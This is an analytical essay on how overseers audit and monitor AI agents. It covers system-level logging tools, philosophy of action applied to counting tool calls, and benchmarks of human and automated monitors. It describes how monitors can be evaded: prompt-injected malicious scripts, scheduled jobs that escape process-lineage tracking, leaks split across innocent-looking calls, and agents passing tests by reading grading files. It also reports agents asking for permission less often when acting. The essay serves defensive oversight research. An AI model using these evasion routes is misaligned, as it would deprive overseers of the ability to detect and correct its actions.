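A separate experiment by Bühler and colleagues did involve actions that trajectories hide. They planted instructions in the guidance meant to make the agent run a malicious script, using one attack from each of five categories. They ran each task five times with the planted instructions and five times without. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs that contained one, and fixed rules about system calls caught 14 of those 18. The rules raised no false alerts in the other 32 runs.

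All four misses were the same attack. The script added an attacker's address to a project's settings as a place the agent might later send code. The agent was allowed to edit the settings file, and nothing left the machine during the run. Even if the record contained every relevant file access, those accesses would not violate the rules, because the harm depended on the agent later sending code to that address.

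### Matching system events to the model's messages

Zheng and colleagues call the mismatch between what the model asks for and what the system records a semantic gap. Their tool, AgentSight, tries to close it by reading the traffic between the agent and the model before encryption or after decryption, while also recording what the agent's programs do. It then matches events to messages using three clues:

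- Process lineage: the program that caused the event was started by the agent, or by a program that the agent had started.
- Time: the event came shortly after a message from the model, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Arguments: a file name, web address or command in the message also appears in the system call.

AgentSight uses a second language model to flag matched events that look suspicious. In tests on three programming tasks, AgentSight slowed the agent by 2.9 percent on average.

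In the invoice run, lineage connects the upload to the agent, because the harness started the script and the script started the upload. The other two clues would be less useful. The outside server's address appears only in the script, so it matches nothing the model wrote. If packing the invoices takes a minute, the upload also starts long after the time window has closed.

Lineage fails if the script leaves the upload to a program the agent didn't start. Bao and colleagues describe an agent that adds an entry to the operating system's list of scheduled jobs. An hour later, when the agent may have already exited, the system's scheduler runs the attacker's script, which opens a connection that lets the attacker control the machine. AgentSight would not record the attack because it follows only the agent and its descendants, and the agent didn't start the scheduler. Even if AgentSight recorded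 more programs, an hour is far outside its window.

Their remedy, AgentLoupe, labels the things that the agent touches. Each new request to the model gets a number, which passes to any program that the agent starts as a result. A labelled program passes its label to any file it writes, and the file passes the label to any program that later opens it. In a test of the scheduled attack, the script still had its label when the scheduler opened it, so the eventual connection could be traced to the exchange with the model that had produced the script. In another test, one session wrote a malicious instruction into a guidance file, and the file's label linked that session to a later one that obeyed the instruction.

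Labels require less guesswork than a time window, but they can spread too far. A backup program that opens every file on a machine could pick up labels from agents that had nothing to do with it. AgentLoupe limits how labels pass on, but Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often it makes a false link or misses a real one. They tested it on two attacks. They infer from AgentSight's design that AgentSight would have missed both, but they didn't run it on them. In their timing tests, AgentLoupe slowed the agent by 4.5 to 8 percent.

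### What an audit needs

An auditor usually wants to know more than which events took place. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) say an audit's verdict should name the action, its context, whether it complied with a policy, who was responsible and how far the evidence can be trusted. They derive five dimensions of auditability from what each part of the verdict requires of the record. The table applies these dimensions to the case of a manager who has both the trajectory and the system-level record of the invoice run.

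| Dimension | Auditor's question | The invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The trajectory has the call to the script; the system-level record has the deletions and the connection |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Neither record shows whether anybody approved the script, unless the harness logs approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | A rule against sending out customer data is hard to apply if no record marks which files contain such data |
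| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The records lead back to the agent and the script, but not to whoever left the script in the folder |
| Evidence integrity | Can the evidence be trusted? | It depends on whether the script could have edited either record |

Nian and colleagues distinguish between actions that a log *covers* and actions that are *recoverable* from it. If a log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned, it covers the action, but an auditor can't work out what the agent learned. The log doesn't meet the recovery condition because many different queries would produce the same entry. Nian and colleagues propose measuring coverage as the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity as the share of required details recorded for each action. A log can have 100 percent coverage and still lack most of the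 details an auditor needs.

Lifecycle coverage addresses a less obvious gap. In one example, an agent reads customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent reworded it and tried again, or that a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor can't distinguish an ordinary email from an attempt to get round the check.

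They also prove a small result about policies. Suppose a rule requires prior approval for every outside connection, but the log has no field for approvals. By the recovery condition, no one can tell from the log whether any connection complied, however many entries it contains, because a run with approval and a run without it leave the same record. An organisation would do well to write down its rules before it decides what to log, so that the log includes the fields needed to check them.

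Nian and colleagues define four levels of evidence integrity. At the lowest, anyone with access can change entries without detection. At the second, programs can only add entries. At the third, each entry contains a code computed from the previous one, so changing an entry breaks the chain. At the highest, digital signatures let outsiders check the log. These measures protect entries after a program has written them. They would have preserved the entry "archive created", but the manager still would not have learned about the upload.

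### What a complete system-level record leaves out

Suppose the manager has a record of every system call, including the data each program read and sent, and nobody could have altered it. She can then reconstruct the deletions and the upload with near certainty. The record would still leave out three things she is likely to care about.

A system call reveals an agent's purpose no better than a tool call does. Bao and colleagues observe that whether adding a scheduled job is harmless or malicious depends on the request that prompted it. When the two readers of AgentSpy's reports couldn't tell what a run had been for, they turned to the trajectory, where the agent had written its reasoning. Matching that text to system events helps, but it shows only which words came before an event and may have led to it.

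Authorisation is missing from the logs for a different reason. The operating system checks whether an account is able to read a file or contact a server, and a record of its decisions shows that the agent's account was able to. Whether anyone had agreed to the upload depends on the manager's request and the company's rules. An upload she asked for and one that would have horrified her can produce the same system calls.

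Public descriptions of agent systems are also vaguer about authorisation than about actions. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, reviewed 63 public documents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Monitoring or traces of an agent's actions were clearly visible in 37 documents, but the limits of its authority were clearly visible in only 17, partly visible in 38 and unclear in 8. They note that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or which policy allowed the message.

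These counts don't show how many companies fail to record authorisation. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents for their detail about how agents run, one person did the main coding, and a company may keep records that it doesn't describe in public. Many of the papers were about what agents can do, so it's not very surprising that they don't mention permission. But an overseer who builds her own logs from published designs will find far more help with recording tool calls than with recording who allowed them.

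The record also covers only what happens on the machine. It can show that the archive left, but not whether the outside server kept it, passed it on or rejected it as too large. AgentLoupe's labels would not help, because they are stored in the memory of one computer's operating system, and the outside server runs its own operating system. Similarly, the manager's records show that the mail server accepted the email to the accountant, but she would have to ask the accountant whether it arrived.

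Shi and DiFranzo add that the people affected may have no record at all. If an agent cancels a trip for several travellers, the company that runs it may have a full log of the calls, while a traveller sees only that her booking is gone. Thirty of the 63 documents clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, but only one clearly described a way for anyone to challenge what a system had done, and that one was a general design for contestable AI, not a description of a running agent. If the invoices included customers' bank details, the upload could likewise harm those customers without their ever learning that an agent had run the script.

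## When a task takes hundreds of tool calls, which of them is the action?

In its closing message for the invoice run, the agent reports doing two things, archiving the invoices and notifying the accountant. The trajectory lists four calls, and the system-level record may contain thousands of entries. All three could be accurate, so the manager has to decide what counts as one action before she can count how many the agent performed. Her decision also affects what she can observe, since she may see every call clearly and still miss what the calls accomplish together.

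### The man at the pump

The standard example comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man moves his arm up and down at a pump handle, and in doing so pumps contaminated water, refills a house's supply and poisons the people who live there. Anscombe holds that he performs only one action, however many true descriptions it has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, she compared the opposite view to treating the man who wrote *David Copperfield* and the man who wrote *Bleak House* as two men, when both are Dickens.

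Asking Anscombe's question "Why?" puts these descriptions in order, as it did for the person making tea. But the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* notes that the answers often extend into the future, and once they do, they give only the man's further aims, not descriptions of what is happening now. Like the person eating a colleague's cookie, he may also be unaware that some of the descriptions are true.

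Davidson (1971), in *Agency*, reached the same count by thinking about effects. A man moves his finger, which flicks a switch, turns on a light and alerts a prowler. We can say that he moved his finger or that he alerted the prowler, depending on how many of the consequences we include. Joel Feinberg had named this the accordion effect. Davidson argued that the man acted only once, when he moved his finger, and that the consequences give us more ways to describe that one action.

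The accordion has a basic action at its centre, something a person does directly rather than by doing something else. Most philosophers have thought that there must be basic actions, because someone who always had to do another thing first could never begin. Davidson held that they are all bodily movements, and concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies" and "the rest is up to nature." He used "movement" broadly enough that it might even cover deciding.

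Alvin Goldman counted differently. On his view, acts differ whenever the properties they involve differ, so moving an arm, pumping water and poisoning a household are three acts. This has an awkward result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out: a man who pumps water at noon while smiling seems to perform several pumpings at once. But Goldman and others had an argument against the single action. It seems true that the man's moving his arm ($m$) caused his poisoning of the household ($p$). If the two are identical, then

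$$m \text{ caused } p \;\wedge\; m = p \;\Rightarrow\; m \text{ caused } m$$

and the movement caused itself. Davidson would reject the first premise. He says that when he closes a door, the movement of his hand causes the door's closing, but it doesn't cause *his closing* of the door, which is the movement itself under another description. Likewise, the man's movement causes the household to fall ill, not his poisoning of them. I find this reply convincing about causes, but it leaves a problem about time.

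### Counting the four calls

In *Actions, Adjuncts, and Agency*, Pietroski (1998) looks for a position between the two. John Wilkes Booth shot Abraham Lincoln by pulling a trigger. He shot Lincoln with a pistol, but he pulled the trigger with his finger. If the pulling and the shooting were one event, it would be odd that only the shooting was done with a pistol.

Pietroski answers that the shooting is a complex event, like the toppling of a line of dominoes. An event $D$ *grounds* an event $E$ if both occur, $D$ is part of $E$, and $D$ causes every part of $E$ that isn't part of $D$. The fall of the first domino grounds the toppling of the line. Similarly, one action of Booth's grounds both the pulling and the shooting, although the shooting also includes the bullet's flight.

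To apply these accounts to the invoice run, suppose that making a tool call is an AI agent's equivalent of a basic action.

| Account | The second call, which runs the script | The whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Anscombe and Davidson | One action, with at least four descriptions: running the script, archiving the invoices, deleting the originals and uploading a copy | Four actions |
| Goldman | At least four acts, one for each of those properties | Far more than four, with no obvious total |
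| Pietroski | One action, which grounds several overlapping events | Four actions and a larger number of events |

The first and third accounts give four actions because one call doesn't cause the next the way a finger movement causes a light to come on. Davidson treats loading and aiming a gun as separate, preparatory actions that someone has to take before she can hit a target, and listing the folder is similar.

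On Davidson's account, the call and the upload are one action, so the manager who reads the second call in her log is reading about the upload, even if she doesn't know it can be described that way. Someone who watches Hamlet stab the man behind the curtain sees him kill Polonius, whether or not she knows who was there. The refused deletion of the contracts is consistent with this account. The agent made the call and deleted nothing, so not every such call is a deletion, just as not every shot is a killing. On Goldman's account, the uploading is a further act, and her log omits it. Whether an action is missing from the trajectory she reads therefore depends partly on how we count actions, but she lacks the same fact either way.

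Davidson also counts an event as someone's action only if it is intentional under some description, a condition that an AI agent may not meet. An officer who presses a button to order tea, and so fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, has sunk the *Bismarck*, but he hasn't if a wave throws him against the button. And if a batter hits a ball through a window, we say that the batter broke the window, not that the bat did. If a language model has no intentions at all, "the agent uploaded the invoices" only means that its call caused the upload. If the agent ran the script intentionally, then it did upload the invoices, just as the officer sank the ship, even though nothing it had received mentioned an upload.

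### When did the agent leak the invoices?

Anscombe saw that it is hard to say when the man at the pump does the poisoning, since nobody falls ill until later. In Davidson's version, a queen pours poison into a king's ear. Davidson thinks she has finished killing the king once she has moved her hand, because nothing remains for her to do.

Judith Jarvis Thomson and others object that a killing isn't over until the victim dies. Booth shot Lincoln on the evening of 14 April 1865, and Lincoln died the next morning. We can say that Booth shot Lincoln on the 14th but Lincoln didn't die until the 15th. If we replace "shot" with "killed", the sentence sounds wrong.

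Defenders of the single action can compare this to saying that a man married his widow. He did marry the woman who later became his widow, though the sentence sounds absurd. Similarly, the shot was the killing, although nobody could truthfully have called it one that evening. Pietroski accepts part of each view, holding that Booth's own contribution ended in the theatre but that the killing was a longer event that included Lincoln's death.

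Suppose the agent runs the archive script at 10:00, the manager stops watching at 10:05, and the last of the copy reaches the outside server at 10:07. On Davidson's account, she watched the whole leak, though it wasn't yet a leak of the complete archive. On Thomson's, she left before it was over. If the agent scheduled a job for the following week, the gap would grow from two minutes to several days.

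An investigator can avoid this dispute by recording when the agent made the call and when the last effect occurred. The time of the call shows which step an approval prompt could have stopped, and the time of the last effect shows how long anyone had to cut the connection.

### Is a tool call really basic?

The number of calls in a run depends heavily on the tools. An agent can delete a hundred files with a hundred calls, with one command that matches all their names, or by writing and running a short program, and the result is the same. If the harness offered only a tool that deletes one file at a time, the agent would need a hundred calls and would look much busier than if it had used one command.

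Michael Thompson doubts that there are basic actions. Someone who pushes a stone across a yard first pushes it halfway, and before that a quarter of the way. She does each stretch intentionally, so we never reach a smallest action by which she does the rest. With tool calls, the software determines where this division seems to stop, because a harness doesn't normally run half a command. Thompson's argument is therefore a reason not to treat each line of a trajectory as one action just because the harness records it on its own line.

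Even when a task has only one important call, deciding whether the agent made it takes judgement. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests when AI agents should check with their users, using 156 short scenarios that each contain one proposed action. In one, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the bin is reasonable, but permanently deleting it may not be, and the two calls might differ in only one argument.

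In part of the study, ten models had to carry out 48 of the tasks with simulated tools, without seeing the proposed action. A program then checked whether their calls matched it. For 29 of these tasks, the wording settled every detail of the call. On those 29, the models made 1,011 calls to the expected tool, and a strict rule that required every argument to match accepted 600 of them, or 59 percent. Two reviewers judged a sample of 200 calls without knowing which model had made them or whether the rule had accepted them. Pochampally weighted their answers to represent the full set, and estimated that 93.9 percent of the 1,011 calls carried out the intended action based on one reviewer's answers, and 96.0 percent based on the other's. Most of the strict rule's rejections were over formatting. A more lenient program, which Pochampally wrote afterwards, accepted 89 percent.

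The reviewers gave the same label to 97 percent of the sampled calls, but they would often have agreed by chance, because each called nearly everything a match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.970 - 0.904}{1 - 0.904} \approx 0.69$$

The two reviewers' agreement was good but not perfect, and half of their six disagreements were about profile biographies that a model had reworded. Whether a reworded biography is the same update depends on whether the user cared about the wording, which comparing arguments can't settle. Both reviewers came from Pochampally's lab, so outsiders might have judged differently. Because each scenario has one proposed action, the study doesn't test the harder job of matching a long series of calls to one action.

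It can also be unclear which action a user's approval covers. A plain yes to "Shall I delete these, or move them to the archive?" doesn't identify either option. When a model stopped to ask a question, Pochampally's program replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The model went on to make the call in 117 of 120 cases after simple requests for permission, but in only 65 percent of cases when its question had offered an alternative.

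The most worrying result for overseers is that every model asked the user less often when it was acting than when it was judging a proposed action in the same scenario. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5 percent of its judgements but only 4.2 percent of the tasks it carried out. The two settings also differed in their response formats and in whether they mentioned permission, so Pochampally can't confirm that models are more careful when somebody has already singled out and described the action. A separate test with written rules found no clear effect of showing the action, but the models made almost no mistakes in that test, so it had little chance of detecting one. Whatever the cause, a model's cautious verdict on a described action is poor evidence that it will stop and ask before taking that action itself.

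### A disclosure that neither call contains

Longer tasks add a problem that careful matching of single calls can't solve. Suppose an agent reads a confidential customer file and later emails a business partner a document called "weekly update". Reading the file and sending the update are both part of its job. If the agent has copied customer details into the document, the two steps together disclose a secret, though neither would alone.

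Consider a monitor that scores each call separately, with $c(a_i) = 1$ for a suspicious call and 0 otherwise, and flags a run if any call is suspicious:

$$F(a_1,\dots,a_n) = \max_i c(a_i)$$

If the monitor correctly clears runs in which the agent only reads the file and runs in which it only sends the update, then $c$ is 0 for both calls, so the monitor also clears a run that contains both. This assumes that the email call looks the same in each case, as it would if it contained only the attachment's name. If the call contained the full text, a monitor that already had the customer details could spot them. Otherwise, something has to connect the two calls, such as a person's memory or a label that follows the data.

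None of the three ways of counting makes the disclosure easy to find. Davidson would presumably say that the agent disclosed the secret by sending the email, and that reading the file was preparation. The disclosure would then be in the log entry for the email, but an overseer who reads only that entry won't recognise it, because she has to know what came before.

### Watching an unfinished action

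Sometimes the overseer has to know what comes afterwards. An agent can be doing something that it never finishes, like the woman stopped halfway through raising her arm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Davidson's examples, such as flicking a switch, are mostly brief and complete, which makes unfinished actions easy to overlook.

Suppose the manager watches the agent copy 200 contracts into a new folder. It could be backing them up, reorganising them, or collecting them for an upload. She can see that it is copying files, but which larger task this belongs to depends on steps it hasn't taken yet.

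A person's intention can determine what she is doing before she has finished doing it. A woman who means to write a letter is writing it even while she cooks a snack, because she will return to it and her plan guides what she does. Kevin Falvey calls this feature of actions in progress "openness". An AI agent may have written a plan that plays a similar part. But suppose that, after copying the contracts, the agent reads a web page where an attacker has planted an instruction to upload the folder, and it obeys. It would be wrong to say that the agent had been stealing the contracts all along. Until the agent read the page, the manager could have been right that it was backing them up, even though it never completed a backup.

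For this purpose, a log that she reads the next day has an advantage over a live screen because it includes the later entries. A live screen lets her intervene, but she may have to do so before she knows what she is stopping.

Some philosophers would include more of the calls in a single action than Davidson does. On their view, checking the fridge, buying milk and breaking the eggs are all phases of making an omelette, and any line between preparing and doing is largely arbitrary. Listing the invoice folder would then be an early part of archiving, and the closing message's count of two would be reasonable. This view suits a task of several hundred calls much better than counting each call as an action. However, the reader has to know which calls belong to which activity, and a chronological list doesn't show that when an agent switches between jobs.

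### When the parts are in different logs

An agent can also give part of its task to a subagent, which is another AI agent with its own loop and often its own log. Suppose a main agent asks one subagent to summarise the customer file and another to send the weekly update. The first subagent's log shows that it read a file and returned a summary. The second's shows that it sent an email containing text from the main agent. A reader could connect the two through the main agent's log, but only by noticing that the summary from the first subagent is the text passed to the second.

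It is also less clear whose action the disclosure is. In a footnote, Davidson imagines that Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, and Smith does so intentionally. We wouldn't say that Jones shot Clifford, and we might hesitate to say that Jones killed him. The accordion effect seems to extend an action easily through pistols and scripts, but not through other people's decisions. If a subagent counts as making decisions, "the main agent sent the secret" may be false even though the main agent's instructions led to the email. If a subagent is more like a script, the sentence is true. An overseer who wants to fix the problem can leave this question open and record what each agent passed to the others.

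That requires access to all the logs. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents deal with one another on the open internet with nobody in charge. In the first, the manager's company can combine the logs. In the other two, part of the action may be in a log that belongs to someone else. Reid and colleagues also warn that groups of agents may acquire capabilities that no individual agent has. An evaluator who tested each agent alone could miss these for the same reason that a monitor that checks calls one at a time misses the disclosure.

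### Seeing someone build a wall

An overseer who reads only some of an agent's 300 calls might still reasonably claim to have observed it fix a program or archive a year's invoices. We can truthfully say we watched a man build a wall even if we only looked up from time to time and went indoors for lunch. If perceiving an action meant perceiving all its parts, nobody would ever have perceived one that took longer than a few seconds.

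I think the reply works against anyone who demands to see every step. But it relies on several kinds of continuity that an agent's run may lack. We see the same man each time we look, and probably nobody else laid bricks in between. His work stays in the wall, so a glance after lunch shows roughly what we missed. And the bricks are much alike, so the ones we saw him lay are a fair guide to the rest.

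With an AI agent, a subagent or a scheduled program may have done the work between two glances. Some tasks do leave a kind of wall, such as a program that grows in a folder, but an email or an upload may leave nothing in the place where the overseer is looking. The calls are also much less alike than bricks. Suppose she reads 30 of the 300 calls, chosen at random. If half of them contain some careless mistake, she is almost certain to find one. If a single call does all the harm, her chance of reading it is 10 percent. If the harm comes from two calls that look innocent apart, her chance of reading both is

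$$\frac{30}{300} \times \frac{29}{299} \approx 1\%$$

and she would still have to notice the connection.

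## How well do people and automated monitors follow a long run?

Overseers usually focus on the agent's calls where they expect trouble, skim the rest, and increasingly leave the reading to software. Whether anyone notices an important call therefore depends on how overseers divide their attention and how well monitors direct it.

### What developers say they do

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, most of them daily. Thirteen had been programming for at least seven years, and 12 worked for the same company as the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. The interviewer let the developers say what oversight meant to them, then asked what they did before, during and after an agent's run.

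Most of the people overseeing the agent never looked at its reasoning as it worked, and those who did only skimmed it. They relied instead on indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long. Catching a mistake early didn't always help. One developer found that a misdirected agent wouldn't get back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Developers did much of their oversight before the prompt. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with the agent, and split the work into pieces small enough to test separately. Some of these steps reduce the number of things that could have happened in a run, though none lets an overseer see more of it. If the harness enforces a ban on deleting files, for example, a developer can rule out deletions without evidence from the log.

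An agent may not follow its plan, yet several developers treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. This was one of four shortcuts they used when reviewing finished work. They also took passing tests to mean that the code was correct, although AgentSpy's users found agents that had passed by opening the grading files. They skimmed summaries for anything odd, and they trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

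The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which Dhanorkar and colleagues think is a key reason they didn't watch. Agents can now work for much longer than they could in the summer of 2025. The interviews are therefore better evidence about short tasks than about how people would oversee a run of several hours. The developers were also describing their own behavior, and they may be less careful when busy than they said.

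### Approving, watching and reviewing

Requiring approval for each step is the surest way to stop a harmful action, because the agent has to wait. A manager who reads the prompts can catch a payment to the wrong account or a command that deletes the wrong folder, but not what an approved script does once it starts. She may also approve two steps that together leak information if each looks innocent on its own.

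Watching live is better for problems that develop over several steps. The agent may repeat a failed command, drift from the task or refund the same customer three times. The manager can stop it when she notices the pattern, but by then she may have lost the money from two refunds. Somebody also has to keep watching for the whole run.

A later review can cover the whole run. The reviewer can go back from a suspicious email to the file that the agent read an hour earlier, and can compare the trajectory with other records. Later review is therefore the best of the three for finding harm spread over calls that are far apart, but only some of that harm can be undone. The manager could restore the deleted invoices from a backup, but she couldn't retrieve the copy on the outside server.

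It would seem sensible to require approval for irreversible actions and review the rest afterwards. That depends on people reading the approval prompts.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents ask for permission so often that users develop "approval fatigue" and no longer pay close attention to what they approve. It also argues that agents produce plans, reasoning, tool calls and results faster than anyone can study them.

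In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think the same happens to people who supervise agents, who judge an agent's actions less well as their own skills and awareness of the work fade. Their careless approvals could then be used as feedback to train later models.

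The evidence for this decline in skills is weaker than the evidence for the volume of material. Some of it comes from older automation or from people writing essays with chatbots. For coding agents, Mitchell and colleagues cite the interviews with developers, a study that shares an author with their paper. The developers were interviewed only once, so the study can't show that anyone's skills got worse.

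A supporter of human oversight could also argue that overseers now focus on what is more useful to check. Dhanorkar and colleagues call the developers' shortcuts necessary adaptations. A developer who writes careful tests and reads the results may find more mistakes than one who tries to read all the code. This is a good reply when the tests would reveal the failure, but tests of an archive script wouldn't reveal an upload that their author hadn't thought to test for.

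To improve human oversight, Mitchell and colleagues want interfaces that make people pause at important moments, and employers who rotate overseers and help them keep their skills. These measures could reduce fatigue, but they would help less with the volume of calls, since even a rested and highly skilled overseer can't read hundreds of calls as quickly as an agent makes them.

### What EU law expects an overseer to notice

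The European Union's AI Act nonetheless relies on human overseers for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically, including events that help to identify risks. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the systems effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, interpret outputs correctly, override or stop the system, and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. This assumes that a competent person will recognise an anomaly from what the system shows, but none of the four entries in the invoice run's trajectory looks anomalous. A stop button doesn't solve this problem, and Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating the availability of a takeover button as proof of effective control.

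These duties don't apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed the obligations for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type. It adds that agents aren't necessarily high-risk. The category covers safety components of certain products and uses in listed areas such as education and the administration of justice, so an agent that archives invoices may never fall under either article.

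### Finding the decision a user should check

If people can't read everything, a monitor might show them where to look. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests how well language models do this for software work, with three subsets of 100 examples each.

In **SpecGAP**, the monitor gets a program and a document describing what the program should do. The researchers deleted 484 rules from the documents, about five from each, and checked that the remaining text didn't reveal them. A deleted rule might be how a test scores unanswered questions. The monitor has to search the code for consequential behaviour that the document no longer specifies. For the answer key, two independent searches matched each deleted rule to the code, and human reviewers chose between the results or corrected them.

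In **SilentSwap**, the document stays intact but the code contains five hidden changes. For example, a change might make the code accept answers with a similar meaning instead of requiring an exact match. AI tools proposed and wrote the changes, 500 in all. Each change had to pass the program's existing tests and fail a new test written to detect it. To check that the changes didn't interfere with one another, the researchers also required each new test to fail when its own change was present, whether alone or with the other four, and to pass when only the other four were present.

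**FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor receives the session up to just before the objection and must name the one decision the user should check, citing one or two entries as evidence. In an illustrative case, an agent deletes saved data during a clean-up although the user wanted to keep it.

Two people independently reviewed the answer keys for each subset and agreed on 92 to 94 percent of the items. But FeedbackTrace is easier than real monitoring in one respect, because the prompt tells the monitor that there is a decision to find. It also contains only decisions that users noticed and objected to, while an overseer may most need help with those that nobody noticed.

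Sun and colleagues tested each model with and without an aid they call an evidence graph. A program builds the graph without using a language model. For a session, it combines each user request with the agent's actions and replies, groups these by task, and links tasks that follow or refer to one another. For code, it groups each result with the conditions and operations that produce it, and links functions that call one another or share data. Every item includes a reference to its source, which the monitor can cite.

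The table gives five of the benchmark's nine measures. Each cell shows the score without the graph, then the score with it.

| Monitor | SpecGAP: missing rules identified | SilentSwap: changes located | SilentSwap: changes explained | FeedbackTrace: decision identified | FeedbackTrace: correct entry cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.25 / 0.33 | 0.40 / 0.46 | 0.27 / 0.29 | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.53 / 0.57 |
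| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.28 / 0.39 | 0.42 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 / 0.51 | 0.46 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.38 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.38 / 0.37 | 0.26 / 0.49 | 0.13 / 0.16 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.54 / 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.12 / 0.22 | 0.29 / 0.41 | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.34 / 0.37 |
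| Kimi K3 | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.56 / 0.71 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.44 / 0.52 | 0.51 / 0.57 |

GLM-5.3 got the best score for identifying the decision in a real session, 0.52. Two other language models compared each answer with the key and gave 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for anything else. The score is the average, so 0.52 doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 found 52 percent of the decisions. Out of 100 decisions, a monitor could get 0.52 by matching 52 fully and missing 48, or by matching 4 fully and 96 in part. One of the judges, GLM-5.2, belongs to the same model family as GLM-5.3.

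The other measures also need careful interpretation. A monitor gets full credit for a program only if it correctly explains all five hidden changes, half credit if it explains four, and none if it explains three. The SpecGAP score combines the share of a monitor's findings that match deleted rules with the share of deleted rules it finds, so a monitor can't do well by listing everything in the code.

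The graph helped all eight models locate hidden changes and cite correct entries. It improved the best score on identifying decisions much less, and that score was already 0.51 without it. The graph seems to bring several weaker monitors roughly up to the level of the best one, but no monitor much beyond it.

Sun and colleagues found that models did worse on longer sessions. They divided the sessions into thirds by length and averaged the results of three models. Without the graph, the models cited a correct entry in 67 percent of the shortest sessions and 42 percent of the longest. The graph raised the figure for the longest sessions by 11 percentage points, to about 53 percent, which is still well below the figure for the shortest. The researchers didn't vary the length of the same session, so the longer sessions may also have been harder for other reasons.

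Monitors may be able to score higher than this. The eight models ran with reasoning turned off or set to low, and they did not include newer flagship models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### One chance to step in

A monitor that finds a bad decision may still be unable to correct it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether a model can rescue a failing run by changing one action. The runs come from a simulated back office in which agents handle late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. The simulation is deterministic, so the researchers can restore its exact state before any step.

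In the test of later diagnosis, a model reads a whole run and knows that it failed. It chooses a step and a replacement action. The software restores the earlier state, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue, five times over. Since the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, the software also restarts it five times with its own action. If the agent did $a_t$ at step $t$ and the diagnosing model proposes $a'$, the score is

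$$\hat{\rho}(t,a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a_t)$$

where $Y_j$ is 1 if the $j$th continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails.

In one run, an agent failed to send a customer a complete email. Nine of 13 models chose to replace the email at step 43. With most of their replacements, the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five with its own email. Another model made a plausible diagnosis that led to a worse result. It changed the amount of a refund one step earlier, and the agent then failed every time, compared with three successes in five continuations without the change.

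In the live test, a supervising model follows the run without knowing how it will end. It gets a chance to intervene before each irreversible action: a refund, a cancellation, an email, a stock adjustment or a declaration that the task is finished. An average run has about 17 such actions, and the supervisor may replace only one. Canale and Soulis used 62 failed runs, plus 25 successful ones so that they could also count false alarms.

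| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it intervened, out of 62 | Successful runs in which it intervened, out of 25 | Live gain on failing runs (points) | Gain from later diagnosis (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 2 | 45.5 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 3 | 43.5 | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 1 | 35.5 | 32.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 8 | 32.9 | 37.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 3 | 30.6 | 45.2 |

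All five supervisors were good at recognising that a run was in trouble. They differed more in whether their interventions helped. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in early, and 81 percent of its interventions in failing runs made the agent look something up, compared with 41 to 48 percent for the others. The agent still had to use what it read, and could repeat the mistake later.

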